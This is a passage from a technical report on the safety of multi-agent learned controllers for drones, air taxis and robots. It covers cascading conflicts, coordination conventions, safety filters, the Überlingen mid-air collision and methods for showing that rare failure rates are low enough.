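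Another policy was trained at an unrealistic density of 2,000 drones per square mile, or more than 16,000 in the disc. It had fewer intrusions than the policies trained at the test densities. It also beat the geometric rule except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal. However, during its intrusions at 25 or 50 drones per square mile, the drones came closer together than they did in denser traffic. Training in harder conditions than expected therefore helps, but traffic may also be too light for a policy.

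The layout of the airspace can change as well as the density, which is why Aziz and Wei varied both in training.

### Avoidance that causes new conflicts

Dense traffic also means that a turn to resolve one conflict can easily cause another, which rarely happens in light traffic. Suppose aircraft A turns right to avoid B, which puts A in conflict with C. C then turns to avoid A and comes into conflict with D.

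If each avoidance manoeuvre causes m new conflicts on average, one original conflict leads to this many in total:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

That is 1.11 conflicts when m = 0.1, 2 when m = 0.5 and 10 when m = 0.9. If m reaches 1, the chain never ends.

Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, measured such chains by simulating the same traffic with and without avoidance. Their measure is the domino effect parameter:

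DEP = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1

In their model, m grows in proportion to the traffic density ρ and reaches 1 at a maximum density ρₘₐₓ, which gives:

DEP ≈ ρ / (ρₘₐₓ − ρ)

The simulations included up to 1,000 aircraft at one altitude in a square 500 nautical miles on each side. All the aircraft followed a fixed geometric rule, so the chains of conflicts did not come from any fault in learning. With 2.5-mile separation and conflict detection five minutes ahead, the model's maximum density is about 147 aircraft per 10,000 square miles. At a density of 40, the highest simulated, the model predicts about 37% more conflicts with avoidance than without it.

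The model assumes that avoidance does not change how often an aircraft meets a conflict per mile, but in the simulations the fitted rate was about 25% higher with avoidance switched on. When the researchers doubled the required separation, it was 35% higher. The true effect in very dense traffic could be larger, because the program deleted aircraft that avoidance had pushed out of the square.

A longer look-ahead time can make chains worse because each aircraft reacts to more predicted conflicts. Halving it roughly doubles the maximum density in the model but leaves less time to act.

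Shortle and Belle (2013) used NASA's FACET simulator to estimate roughly how often avoidance manoeuvres could cause a conflict with a third aircraft, and found that about one in ten could. If all of those did, m would be 0.1, but Shortle and Belle caution that the true share might be far smaller.

Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra report in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* that geometric rules work very well at moderate densities but are hindered at high densities by the unpredictable behaviour of neighbouring aircraft. Learning can reduce this problem or make it worse. In the 2024 drone study, policies trained at the test density caused more conflicts than the geometric rule, even where they had a similar number of intrusions. Groot and colleagues think this is because the reward did not favour small manoeuvres. Policies trained in denser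 traffic caused fewer conflicts, although the reward didn't count conflicts. In the group's earlier experiments, two of four learned policies limited the domino effect without a reward for doing so.

### From the simulator to real ground

A simulator always differs from the real world in some ways, and in a team one robot's error can mislead the others:

- Wheel slip. A rover measures its progress by counting wheel turns. If its wheels slip by 20% on loose sand, it records a 50-metre drive after covering only 40. The team's map then shows 10 metres of ground as explored that no rover has visited, and the other rovers stay away from it.
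- Lighting. An image-recognition network trained on well-lit rooms misses a person in torchlight. The robot marks the room as empty, so nobody checks it again.
- Battery. A robot is supposed to relay messages for 30 minutes, but its cold battery lasts only 20. The robots beyond it lose contact while they are still deep in the building.
- Timing. In the simulator, every action takes effect immediately. On real drones, the camera, network and motors together take 0.2 seconds. Two drones flying toward each other at 5 metres per second each lose 2 metres of the gap before either starts to turn.

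The usual remedy is to vary these conditions in training, for example by choosing a random amount of slip and delay for each run. This teaches the policy to cope with variation, but only in the quantities the designer thought to vary.

Groot and colleagues proposed testing a trained policy in an altered simulator with different wind, traffic or airspace, which is cheaper than immediately testing it in the real world. They would compare it with a policy trained for the new conditions. A large performance gap would show that the first policy depends on details of its original simulator. A small gap would be less informative, because both simulators could share the same mistake.

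### Private conventions

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor. If both move to their own left, they pass safely, and they also pass safely if both move to their own right. If one moves left and the other right, they collide:

| | B moves left | B moves right |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves left** | Pass | Collide |
| **A moves right** | Collide | Pass |

The team reward is the same whichever side they choose, so the side they learn depends on chance. If A happens to move left slightly more often early in training, B collides less by moving left too. That makes left better for A, and soon both always move left. Another pair may settle on the right in the same way.

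If robots learn in pairs to avoid each other, and half of the pairs learn to move left while half learn to move right, each pair will work perfectly on its own. But two robots from different pairs will collide half the time. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses a similar example to explain the problem with self-play, which trains agents only with each other. Testing a pair more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem, because its two robots always make the same choice.

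Real tasks can involve many choices on which agents have to match. If there are five independent choices, each with two equally good options, two agents that haven't trained together have a 1 in 32 chance of matching on all of them.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents that trained together in a cooking game and learned conventions, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to communicate. When they played with unfamiliar partners, some stopped working altogether and others kept delivering the wrong recipe. A rescue robot could similarly learn to pause in a doorway to show that it has searched the room, and a robot from another team might mistake the pause for a fault.

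### Training for unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without any practice together. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes two main approaches: using known symmetries in the task and training with a wide variety of partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method based on symmetry. Suppose two rovers have lost contact and must choose the same meeting point from ten craters. They score 10 points if they meet at any one of nine craters that look alike, and 9 points if they meet at the tenth, which is next to the lander.

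Rovers trained together will settle on one of the nine identical craters, perhaps the one numbered 4 on their map, because meeting there earns more points than meeting at the lander. Strangers who each learned to pick a crater will match only one time in nine, for an average of about 1.1 points. A training method called other-play randomly renumbers the craters for one rover during training, so agreeing on "number 4" no longer helps. Both rovers learn to go to the lander instead, which earns them 9 points every time, even with a stranger trained the same way.

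Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints. Agents trained with other-play scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

But other-play can't train robots to agree on a side of the corridor. If training randomly swaps left and right for one robot, always moving left or always moving right leads to a collision half the time. The robots need a difference that both can see. For example, a robot carrying a load could stop while the other goes around it.

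Methods designed to avoid conventions also fail with partners that already use them, according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024). People follow many conventions, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, and a robot that works with them should learn to follow those too.

In the cooking game, other-play improved scores with unfamiliar partners in most kitchens, but these scores were still far below those of agents that had trained together. Agents trained with a mixed population of partners also scored well below self-play agents. *OvercookedV2* notes that this population was fairly small and that a larger one might have helped.

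### Two drone companies in one airspace

Delivery companies are unlikely to share their policies, so their drones could have this problem. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two companies with ten drones each over a suburb of Dallas. Each company trained its own policy and kept it private, but the drones broadcast their positions and speeds. Every three seconds, each drone could slow down, speed up or hold its speed. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision.

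In some tests, company A had faster drones with longer-range sensors. In others, both companies had the same drones. These were the near mid-air collisions per 100 runs:

| Policies | A's drones better | Same drones |
|---|---|---|
| Both rule-based | 77 | 53 |
| Both learned | 22 | 30 |
| A learned, B rule-based | 0.6 | 14 |

A pair of learned policies was safer than a pair of rule-based ones, but a mixed pair was safest. One likely reason is that the learned policy could adapt to a rule-based partner that never changed.

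When both policies were learned and A had better drones, about 75% of the near mid-air collisions were between drones from different companies. Only 53% of all possible pairs are from different companies, so this is more than expected by chance. But some of the difference may come from the map, because each merging point joins one route from each company.

The two fleets also trained in the same airspace at the same time, so they could adapt to each other. A new company's drones would not have had that chance. Sharifi and colleagues trained each combination five times, so they could test unfamiliar fleets with little extra computation by pairing company A's policy from one training run with company B's from another.

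### Pilots whose intentions are unknown

Human pilots make this harder because they don't follow a fixed policy. Brittain's intention-learning agents use other aircraft's behaviour to predict what they will do, and he also designed them for airspace shared with human pilots.

For example, suppose an aircraft is approaching a fork where it could turn across your path or fly straight on, and both are equally likely. In training, 90% of aircraft that turned slowed down first, while only 10% of those that flew straight on did. If the aircraft slows down, the chance that it will turn is:

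0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose real pilots often slow down for turbulence, so 60% of those flying straight on slow down too. The true chance that a slowing aircraft will turn is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, but the agent still estimates 90%. It may then move to avoid a turn that never happens and cause a conflict with another aircraft. The error arises because the agent trained with pilots who slowed down less often when flying straight, not because it misread the aircraft's speed.

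### Faulty and hostile team-mates

A broken team-mate that keeps acting, but wrongly, can do much more damage than one that stops. Agogino and Tumer's team of simulated rovers still did well after up to 60% of the rovers had stopped working.

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues attacked one agent in a team playing the combat game StarCraft II. They trained a separate network to find actions by that agent that would hurt the team, then made small changes to the agent's observations so that its own policy would choose those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to zero. An assessor who looked only at the reward might conclude that the team was still about half as good as before.

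A random fault would usually do less harm than this deliberate attack, but the attack shows how much a team can depend on each member.

Designers can prepare a team for faults by making agents fail during training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this with two extra learners. One chooses when a fault occurs and which agent has it. The other controls the faulty agent, which may act randomly or as harmfully as possible. Timing matters because a fault does little harm when the agent has nothing important to do.

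The method improved final performance by up to 116.7% in StarCraft battles, 21.4% in a chasing game and 44.6% in a foraging game. These gains are relative to other training methods, so they don't show how close the team came to its fault-free performance. For example, if a fault cut a team's score from 20 to 6, a gain of 116.7% would raise it only to 13.

*AdverSAR* (2022) applies a similar idea to search and rescue in a grid world. It alternates between training the rescue agents against a fixed hostile policy and training the hostile agents against a fixed rescue policy. Training against one opponent can't guarantee anything about an opponent with a different strategy, so the paper's claim that such training can guarantee enough robustness to malicious influences is too strong.

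The largest study of these problems, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), supports that caution. The researchers ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. They trained the teams without disturbances, then tested each team against 13 types of disturbance, including noisy observations, wrong actions and changes to physical properties such as mass. They measured how well each team worked during a disturbance (robustness) and how well it recovered afterwards (resilience).

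Teams that did well in normal conditions usually coped with mild disturbances too, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe. How well a team coped with one type of disturbance was also a poor predictor of how well it coped with another. A team that can handle slightly wrong actions by all its members may fail when a single member has noisy observations. An assessor therefore can't test one kind of fault and assume that the team will handle others.

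Li and colleagues also found that parameter sharing often made teams less robust, possibly because a shared policy comes to depend on every agent following it. In a further analysis, sharing still helped when the agents were alike, as aircraft running the same policy would be. Choosing the best training settings for each task improved robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. But the researchers chose the settings using these same measures, so the gains may be smaller for a new kind of disturbance.

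### Which remedies have worked outside a simulator?

Training for unfamiliar partners has the most evidence from outside simulation, though still limited. Some comes from the preliminary Hanabi games with people. *HOLA-Drone* (2024) also tested a method for drones that pursue a target with team-mates they have never met. The method produced better coordination than those it was compared with, both in simulation and on real Crazyflies, which are small research drones. These tests show that the idea can work on hardware, but flying small drones in a test area is very different from operating a delivery fleet over a city.

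The evidence for varied training conditions is weaker. Groot and colleagues, who trained in denser traffic, and Aziz and Wei, who varied the layouts, tested their methods only in simulation. Li and colleagues say that two of their four types of task model real robots closely enough for policies to transfer to hardware, but they ran their disturbance tests in simulation. Researchers have trained agents with faulty team-mates mostly in games and grid worlds.

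Another remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and switch to a simpler fallback, such as slowing down or calling an operator. A program could check whether there are more aircraft nearby than there ever were in training. It could also run several separately trained networks and treat large differences between their outputs as a warning. Groot and colleagues, Sharifi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did not test this remedy.

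Detecting unfamiliar conditions is harder in a team than for a single robot. In the corridor, an unfamiliar partner that is about to move right looks exactly like a familiar one that is about to move left, so nothing seems unusual until it is too late. The fallback can also cause a distribution shift. If one aircraft detects unfamiliar traffic and slows sharply, neighbours whose training never included this may react badly or switch to their own fallbacks. Designers would therefore have to include aircraft in fallback mode in the training traffic.

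## Can a safety filter prevent the accidents a learned policy would cause?

Nobody can test a learned policy in every possible situation, so designers often add a safety filter to replace its unsafe actions. The filters on the rescue and warehouse robots only had to check cells on a grid. Real vehicles have momentum, so their filters have to act while there is still time to brake or turn. There are three main ways to decide when a filter must act.

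### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula, h, for the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. If a drone must stay 3 metres from a wall, h can be its distance from the wall minus 3. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The designer chooses γ. If γ is 1 per second, a drone 7 metres from the wall has a margin of 4 metres and may approach at up to 4 metres per second. At 5 metres it may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at 3 metres it may not approach at all.

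Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such functions with an optimiser that runs while the vehicle is moving. A filter of this kind works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as flying toward the wall at 3 metres per second.
2. The filter calculates how fast h would shrink.
3. If that is within the limit, the drone carries out the action.
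4. Otherwise, the optimiser finds the permitted action closest to the proposal. At 5 metres from the wall, it would reduce the speed from 3 to 2 metres per second.

Real drones can't change speed instantly. Their motors control acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic method needs a control that affects the rate of change of h directly. One solution is to subtract the stopping distance as well:

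h = distance − 3 − v² / 2b

Here v is the speed toward the wall and b is the maximum deceleration. A drone flying at 4 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop, so it must start braking 7 metres from the wall. If the designer ignores the braking limit, the filter may require more braking than the motors can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, in which the optimiser has no acceptable action to choose.

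Wind also reduces the margin. If it can push the drone toward the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the filter has to lower the drone's own speed limit by that amount. A stronger gust could still push the drone past the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for its filter that likewise assumes disturbances stay within a known bound.

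### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backward from an accident to find the states in which it can no longer be avoided. For example, suppose a drone on a grid is moving 3 cells per step toward a wall and can slow down by 1 cell per step. If it brakes immediately, it will cover 2 more cells, then 1, before it stops. It can stop in time with 3 free cells ahead, but with only 2 it will hit the wall whatever it does.

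A program can find all such hopeless situations in advance:

1. It marks every state in which a vehicle is too close to something.
2. It also marks every state from which all possible actions lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.

In flight, the filter then blocks any action that would take the drone into a marked state.

With two aircraft, the result depends on how the designer assumes the other aircraft will behave. If both will cooperate to avoid a collision, they can safely come fairly close. If the other might do the worst possible thing, the program has to mark many more states as unsafe.

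The method can also produce a barrier function, h. For each state, the program computes the smallest distance two aircraft would reach if both maneuvered to keep that distance as large as possible. Subtracting the required separation gives a value for h that already accounts for braking and turning limits. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) used this combination for air taxis.

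Five numbers describe two air taxis at the same altitude: two for their relative position, one for their relative heading and one for each taxi's speed. Choi and colleagues' program took less than an hour to analyse every combination. A third air taxi raises the total to nine. If the program divides each number into 50 steps, its table grows from about 310 million entries to about 2 quadrillion, far too many to analyse.

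### Switching to a backup controller

A filter can also let the policy act freely as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over safely. The planner that took over from the learned policy in *PA-SaR* had a similar role. At every step, the following happens:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts where the vehicle would be after that action and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there.
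3. If the manoeuvre would be safe, the vehicle carries out the policy's action.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over at once. This is safe because the previous check covered the manoeuvre from the vehicle's current position.

The backup controller is easier to verify than a neural network because it may only have to do one thing, such as brake and hover. But an air taxi flying on its wings can't hover. It would have to circle instead, and at the speed and turning rate Choi and colleagues assume, the circle would be more than 1.1 kilometres wide. The air corridors in their simulation are about 460 metres apart, so an aircraft circling in one would cross into the next.

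All three designs need information that may be hard to get:

| Design | Vehicle motion | Neighbours | Worst-case disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | How each action changes the margin, and the limits on braking and turning | Current positions and speeds, and how they will respond | A bound on how fast it can reduce the margin |
| Reachability analysis | A model of every possible movement | Every action they could take, or a promise to cooperate | A bound included in the advance calculation |
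| Backup controller | A model of the backup manoeuvre | Where they could go before the manoeuvre ends | A bound on how far it could push the vehicle off the predicted path |

### Safe pairs in an unsafe group

A filter that works for every pair of vehicles can fail when there are three. Suppose robots A, B and C are on a line and must stay at least 3 metres apart. A is at 0 metres and moves right at 1 metre per second. B is at 3.5 metres. C is at 7 metres and moves left at the same speed as A.

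The margin for each pair is h = gap − 3, and it may shrink no faster than h itself, so γ is 1. B is 3.5 metres from each neighbour, which leaves a margin of 0.5 metres on both sides. If B moves right at speed v, or left if v is negative, the rules are:

- For A and B, the gap changes at v − 1, so v − 1 ≥ −0.5 and v must be at least +0.5.
- For B and C, the gap changes at −1 − v, so −1 − v ≥ −0.5 and v must be −0.5 or less.

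No speed for B satisfies both rules, though B could easily avoid either neighbour if the other weren't there. The rule for A and C doesn't help, because at 7 metres apart they may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second, and they are approaching at only 2.

If the filter gives A priority, B moves right at 0.5 metres per second and reaches the minimum gap with C after a third of a second. If B had stayed still, the gap would have reached the minimum after half a second.

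Splitting the correction between the robots in each pair doesn't solve this either. If B is standing still, the smallest correction for A and B slows A to 0.75 metres per second and moves B right at 0.25. The smallest correction for B and C moves B left at 0.25, and B can't do both. The robots would be safe for the moment if A and C each slowed to 0.5 metres per second and B stayed still, but finding that solution requires considering all three together.

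Choi and colleagues show the same problem with three simulated air taxis. Any two could have avoided a collision from where they started, but when all three tried to avoid each other, they still came too close. Researchers call such a position a "leaky corner". According to Choi and colleagues, TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment on airliners, and its successor, ACAS X, also rely on a conflict involving no more than two aircraft.

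### Training agents to stay out of leaky corners

Choi and colleagues' remedy is to train agents to avoid such situations and to filter what remains. Their system has three layers:

1. A learned policy steers each agent through its waypoints and tries to avoid having several neighbours close by.
2. If neighbours do come close, a program picks the one with the smallest safety margin.
3. A safety filter based on reachability analysis corrects the agent's action to avoid that neighbour.

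A neighbour is "close" when it is within the conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can avoid it no matter what the neighbour does. Choi and colleagues put this range at 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart. If only one neighbour is within range, the agent can cooperate with it while the others keep away. The policy therefore receives a penalty only when at least two neighbours are within range and at least one of them is getting closer.

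The filter could make learning harder by blocking too many actions. The researchers left it off for the first half of training, then switched it on and gradually increased the required separation.

In the first simulated tests, small drones had to stay 0.5 metres apart. One baseline, DG-PPO, learns a barrier function together with its policy. The other uses a conventional barrier function that engineers designed. With four drones, all three methods worked well. With eight drones, these were the average results over 25 runs:

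| Method | Drones that reached their goal | Time steps with drones too close |
|---|---|---|
| DG-PPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| Conventional barrier function | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered method | 100% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, though 25 runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 14% of runs.

The hardware test used three Crazyflies, which had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter but flown with it. Much of the difference arose because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint, and that drone had to come round again. In a simulated version of the test, with many more runs, flights were slightly faster without the penalty for having several neighbours nearby (16.1 seconds, compared with 16.9). With only three drones,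 training with the filter seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

The hardware test was also easier than real operation. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, and one laptop ran all three policies.

The last tests simulated air taxis around San Francisco Bay that had to stay 1,500 feet apart. In one, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor, and in the other, sixteen flew through two crossing corridors. Each result is an average over 25 runs:

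| Test | Training | Travel time | Share of data with aircraft too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% |
| Merge | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% |
| Merge | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| Crossing | No filter or penalty | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method reduced travel time by about a third in both tests. It also made merging safer, but at the crossing it was barely safer than training without safety measures. Some violations remained in both tests. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee safety only for pairs, and that their system does not yet handle changes in altitude.

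The guarantee also depends on communication. Each agent in a pair solves the same optimisation problem and carries out its own part of the solution. The problem includes both policies' proposed actions, so if one agent has outdated information about the other, they may choose incompatible manoeuvres. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists partial observability and intermittent communication among the open problems for such filters.

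### Gridlock, needless interventions and reliance

Filters can stop vehicles from doing their job. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor and both policies propose moving forward, the closest safe action for each is to stop. If the policies keep proposing this, the robots never move again. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points and cases where a filtered system keeps repeating the same loop. A right-of-way rule can break the deadlock, but the designer has to add it.

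A filter can also intervene when there is no real danger. If a drone flies toward a wall at 5 metres per second and γ is 1, the simple filter starts slowing it when the margin is 5 metres. If γ is 0.5, the filter starts at 10 metres, even if the drone was about to turn away. Intervening later avoids many of these interruptions but requires harder braking. Wabersich and colleagues' filter has a setting for this trade-off, whereas earlier filters of its type usually intervened only at the edge of the safe region.

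A policy may also come to rely on the filter. Suppose a drone trains with a filter that always stops it before a collision, and its reward doesn't include a penalty for being stopped. Nothing in its training teaches it to keep its distance. If the filter fails, the drone may be more dangerous than one that trained without a filter.

The crossing test may show some of this reliance. The policy trained with the filter but without the penalty spent more than twice as much time too close to other aircraft as the policy trained without either. It also had several neighbours within the conflict range in 3.8% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the other policy. But the study doesn't show how much these results varied between training runs.

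Designers can penalise the policy whenever the filter corrects it. Choi and colleagues tried this with six small drones, and the share of cases with several neighbours in range fell from 16.9% to 6.9%. But the average number of waypoints each drone reached, out of three, also fell from 2.33 to 1.74. Penalising the drones for having several neighbours nearby instead reduced the share of cases only to 15.1%, but raised the average to 2.42 waypoints.

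### When two safety layers disagree: Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS units, which coordinate when two aircraft are in danger of colliding and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. The official investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed what happened next:

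| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
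| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending.

BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, concluded that the controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required separation but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS instructions were also designed to separate the aircraft if both crews followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

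TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what was instructed, but only under strict conditions. For example, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending, and the BFU found that they never met the conditions.

The rules at the time did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicted it.

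The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow instructions to climb or descend from TCAS and similar equipment, even if they conflict with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to such an instruction. Once a pilot reports one, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. ICAO's procedures for pilots also give the equipment's instructions priority, according to *ACAS*, a guide for controllers.

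The rule has not fully solved the problem. David Learmount of FlightGlobal described a later incident in which a Boeing 767 pilot received an instruction to descend but followed the controller's instruction to climb. An Airbus A319 was also climbing, and the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reports the opposite mistake, in which pilots ignored the controller after only a traffic warning, when the controller's instructions still apply.

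Adding a learned policy and a filter to an aircraft would create more layers that could conflict. A program can apply a priority rule immediately, but its designers have to write that rule, and every layer has to be notified when another has taken over. At Überlingen, the controller didn't know about the TCAS instructions, so BFU also recommended that ICAO begin developing a way for TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically.

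### Accidents that a filter cannot prevent

Even a correctly designed filter with a clear priority rule can't prevent some accidents:

- Someone steps out from behind a wall 1 metre in front of a robot that needs 2 metres to stop. The filter could prevent this only by slowing the robot at every corner it can't see around.
- A camera misses a person in smoke. If the policy and the filter both use that camera, neither will react.
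- A rover's filter assumes firm ground, but the rover is on loose sand and slides into a rock. The braking model was wrong, so the guarantee didn't apply.
- A rescue robot parks in the only exit. Its filter checks distances to people and walls, and nobody wrote a rule about blocking exits.
- A robot stops in front of unstable rubble, as its filter requires, and the person behind it dies. The filter prevented a collision but couldn't carry out the rescue.
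- Flow management sends too many aircraft into a sector just as a storm closes part of it. Each filter can choose only from the manoeuvres its aircraft still has, and there may be no safe ones left.

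## How can anyone show that the remaining risk is low enough?

Some accidents remain possible with any safety filter, so an assessor needs to know how often they would happen. Running the system and counting the failures takes too long when failures are very rare.

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in N hours is e^(−λN), which drops to 5% when λN is about 3. After N hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N:

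| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would take about 3.4 years to complete them, and a single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer retrains the policy, the count starts again, because the evidence applies only to the old version.

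Even a perfect result would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. If no simulated pilot ever misunderstands an instruction, 3 billion hours of simulation would not test what happens when a real pilot does.

### Aviation's targets

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that planners will accept. For aircraft en route, ICAO's usual target is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of separation vertically, and the same again for sideways and along the route. By the 3/N rule, showing that one of these targets is met would take 600 million flight hours without such an accident. The usual standard for catastrophic equipment failures on an airliner is one in a billion hours.

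These targets are for accident rates, while most simulations of learned separation measure losses of separation. If one in 10,000 losses of separation led to a fatal accident, a target of 5 accidents per billion hours would allow one loss of separation every 20,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take only 60,000 flight hours without a loss of separation.

But the assessor also needs evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure, and a figure from today's traffic might not apply to a learned policy. For example, Brittain and Wei's 2019 reward function penalised near-collisions no more than minor infringements, so a larger share of a trained policy's errors might be near-collisions than with a human controller.

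### Making rare failures less rare

Aircraft are rarely close to each other, so simulating whole flights wastes time. An encounter model describes how often aircraft come close, and at what angles, speeds and rates of climb. Researchers usually build one from radar records. The simulator can then start each run shortly before two aircraft come close.

Suppose an aircraft has one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours. To meet a target of one collision in a billion hours, the chance of a collision per encounter must be below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million simulated encounters without a collision. If each lasts a minute, the total is 50,000 hours instead of 3 billion.

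Earlier testing of the ACAS X family used 1.5 million simulated encounters, according to *Reluplex* (2017). An encounter model suits collision avoidance well because a collision avoidance system acts only once aircraft are close. A learned policy that controls traffic from the start changes which encounters happen, so a model built from today's traffic could misrepresent them.

Importance sampling makes the causes of failure more common in the simulator, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a collision happens only when a pilot reacts late, which has a 1 in 100 chance, and a sensor fails, which has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance. Ordinary simulation would produce, on average, one collision per 100,000 runs. If the simulator instead makes each event happen half the time, about a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each collision is then given a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)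 × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.00004, and 0.25 × 0.00004 gives the correct probability of 1 in 100,000.

This works only if the designer knows which events matter. If garbled radio messages also cause collisions but the designer didn't make them more common in the simulation, they will rarely appear, and the estimate may be far too low.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the causes that a designer hasn't thought of. A reinforcement learning program controls the system's surroundings, such as other aircraft or sensor errors, and tries to make the system fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the process:

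1. The program chooses the disturbances for the next time step.
2. The simulator applies them and lets the system respond.
3. The simulator reports how likely those disturbances were and whether the system has failed.
4. The program receives a reward based on both.

If a run ends without a failure, the standard reward subtracts the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). A near miss therefore scores better than a wide one, which guides the search toward collisions.

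The search also gives priority to likely failures. It should rank a collision that needs three independent events, each with a 1 in 5 chance, above one that needs a single event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the three events coincide once in 125 times. This makes the results more useful for estimating risk than those of Lin and colleagues, who attacked a StarCraft team by looking for the most harmful actions, however unlikely.

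*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers. Comparing the prototype with TCAS also made them more confident that ACAS X would be considerably safer. Their results contributed to the certification case, and RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X.

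A search like this can show that a failure exists but doesn't measure the overall failure rate. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe, or the program may have searched badly.

### From a decision table to 45 networks

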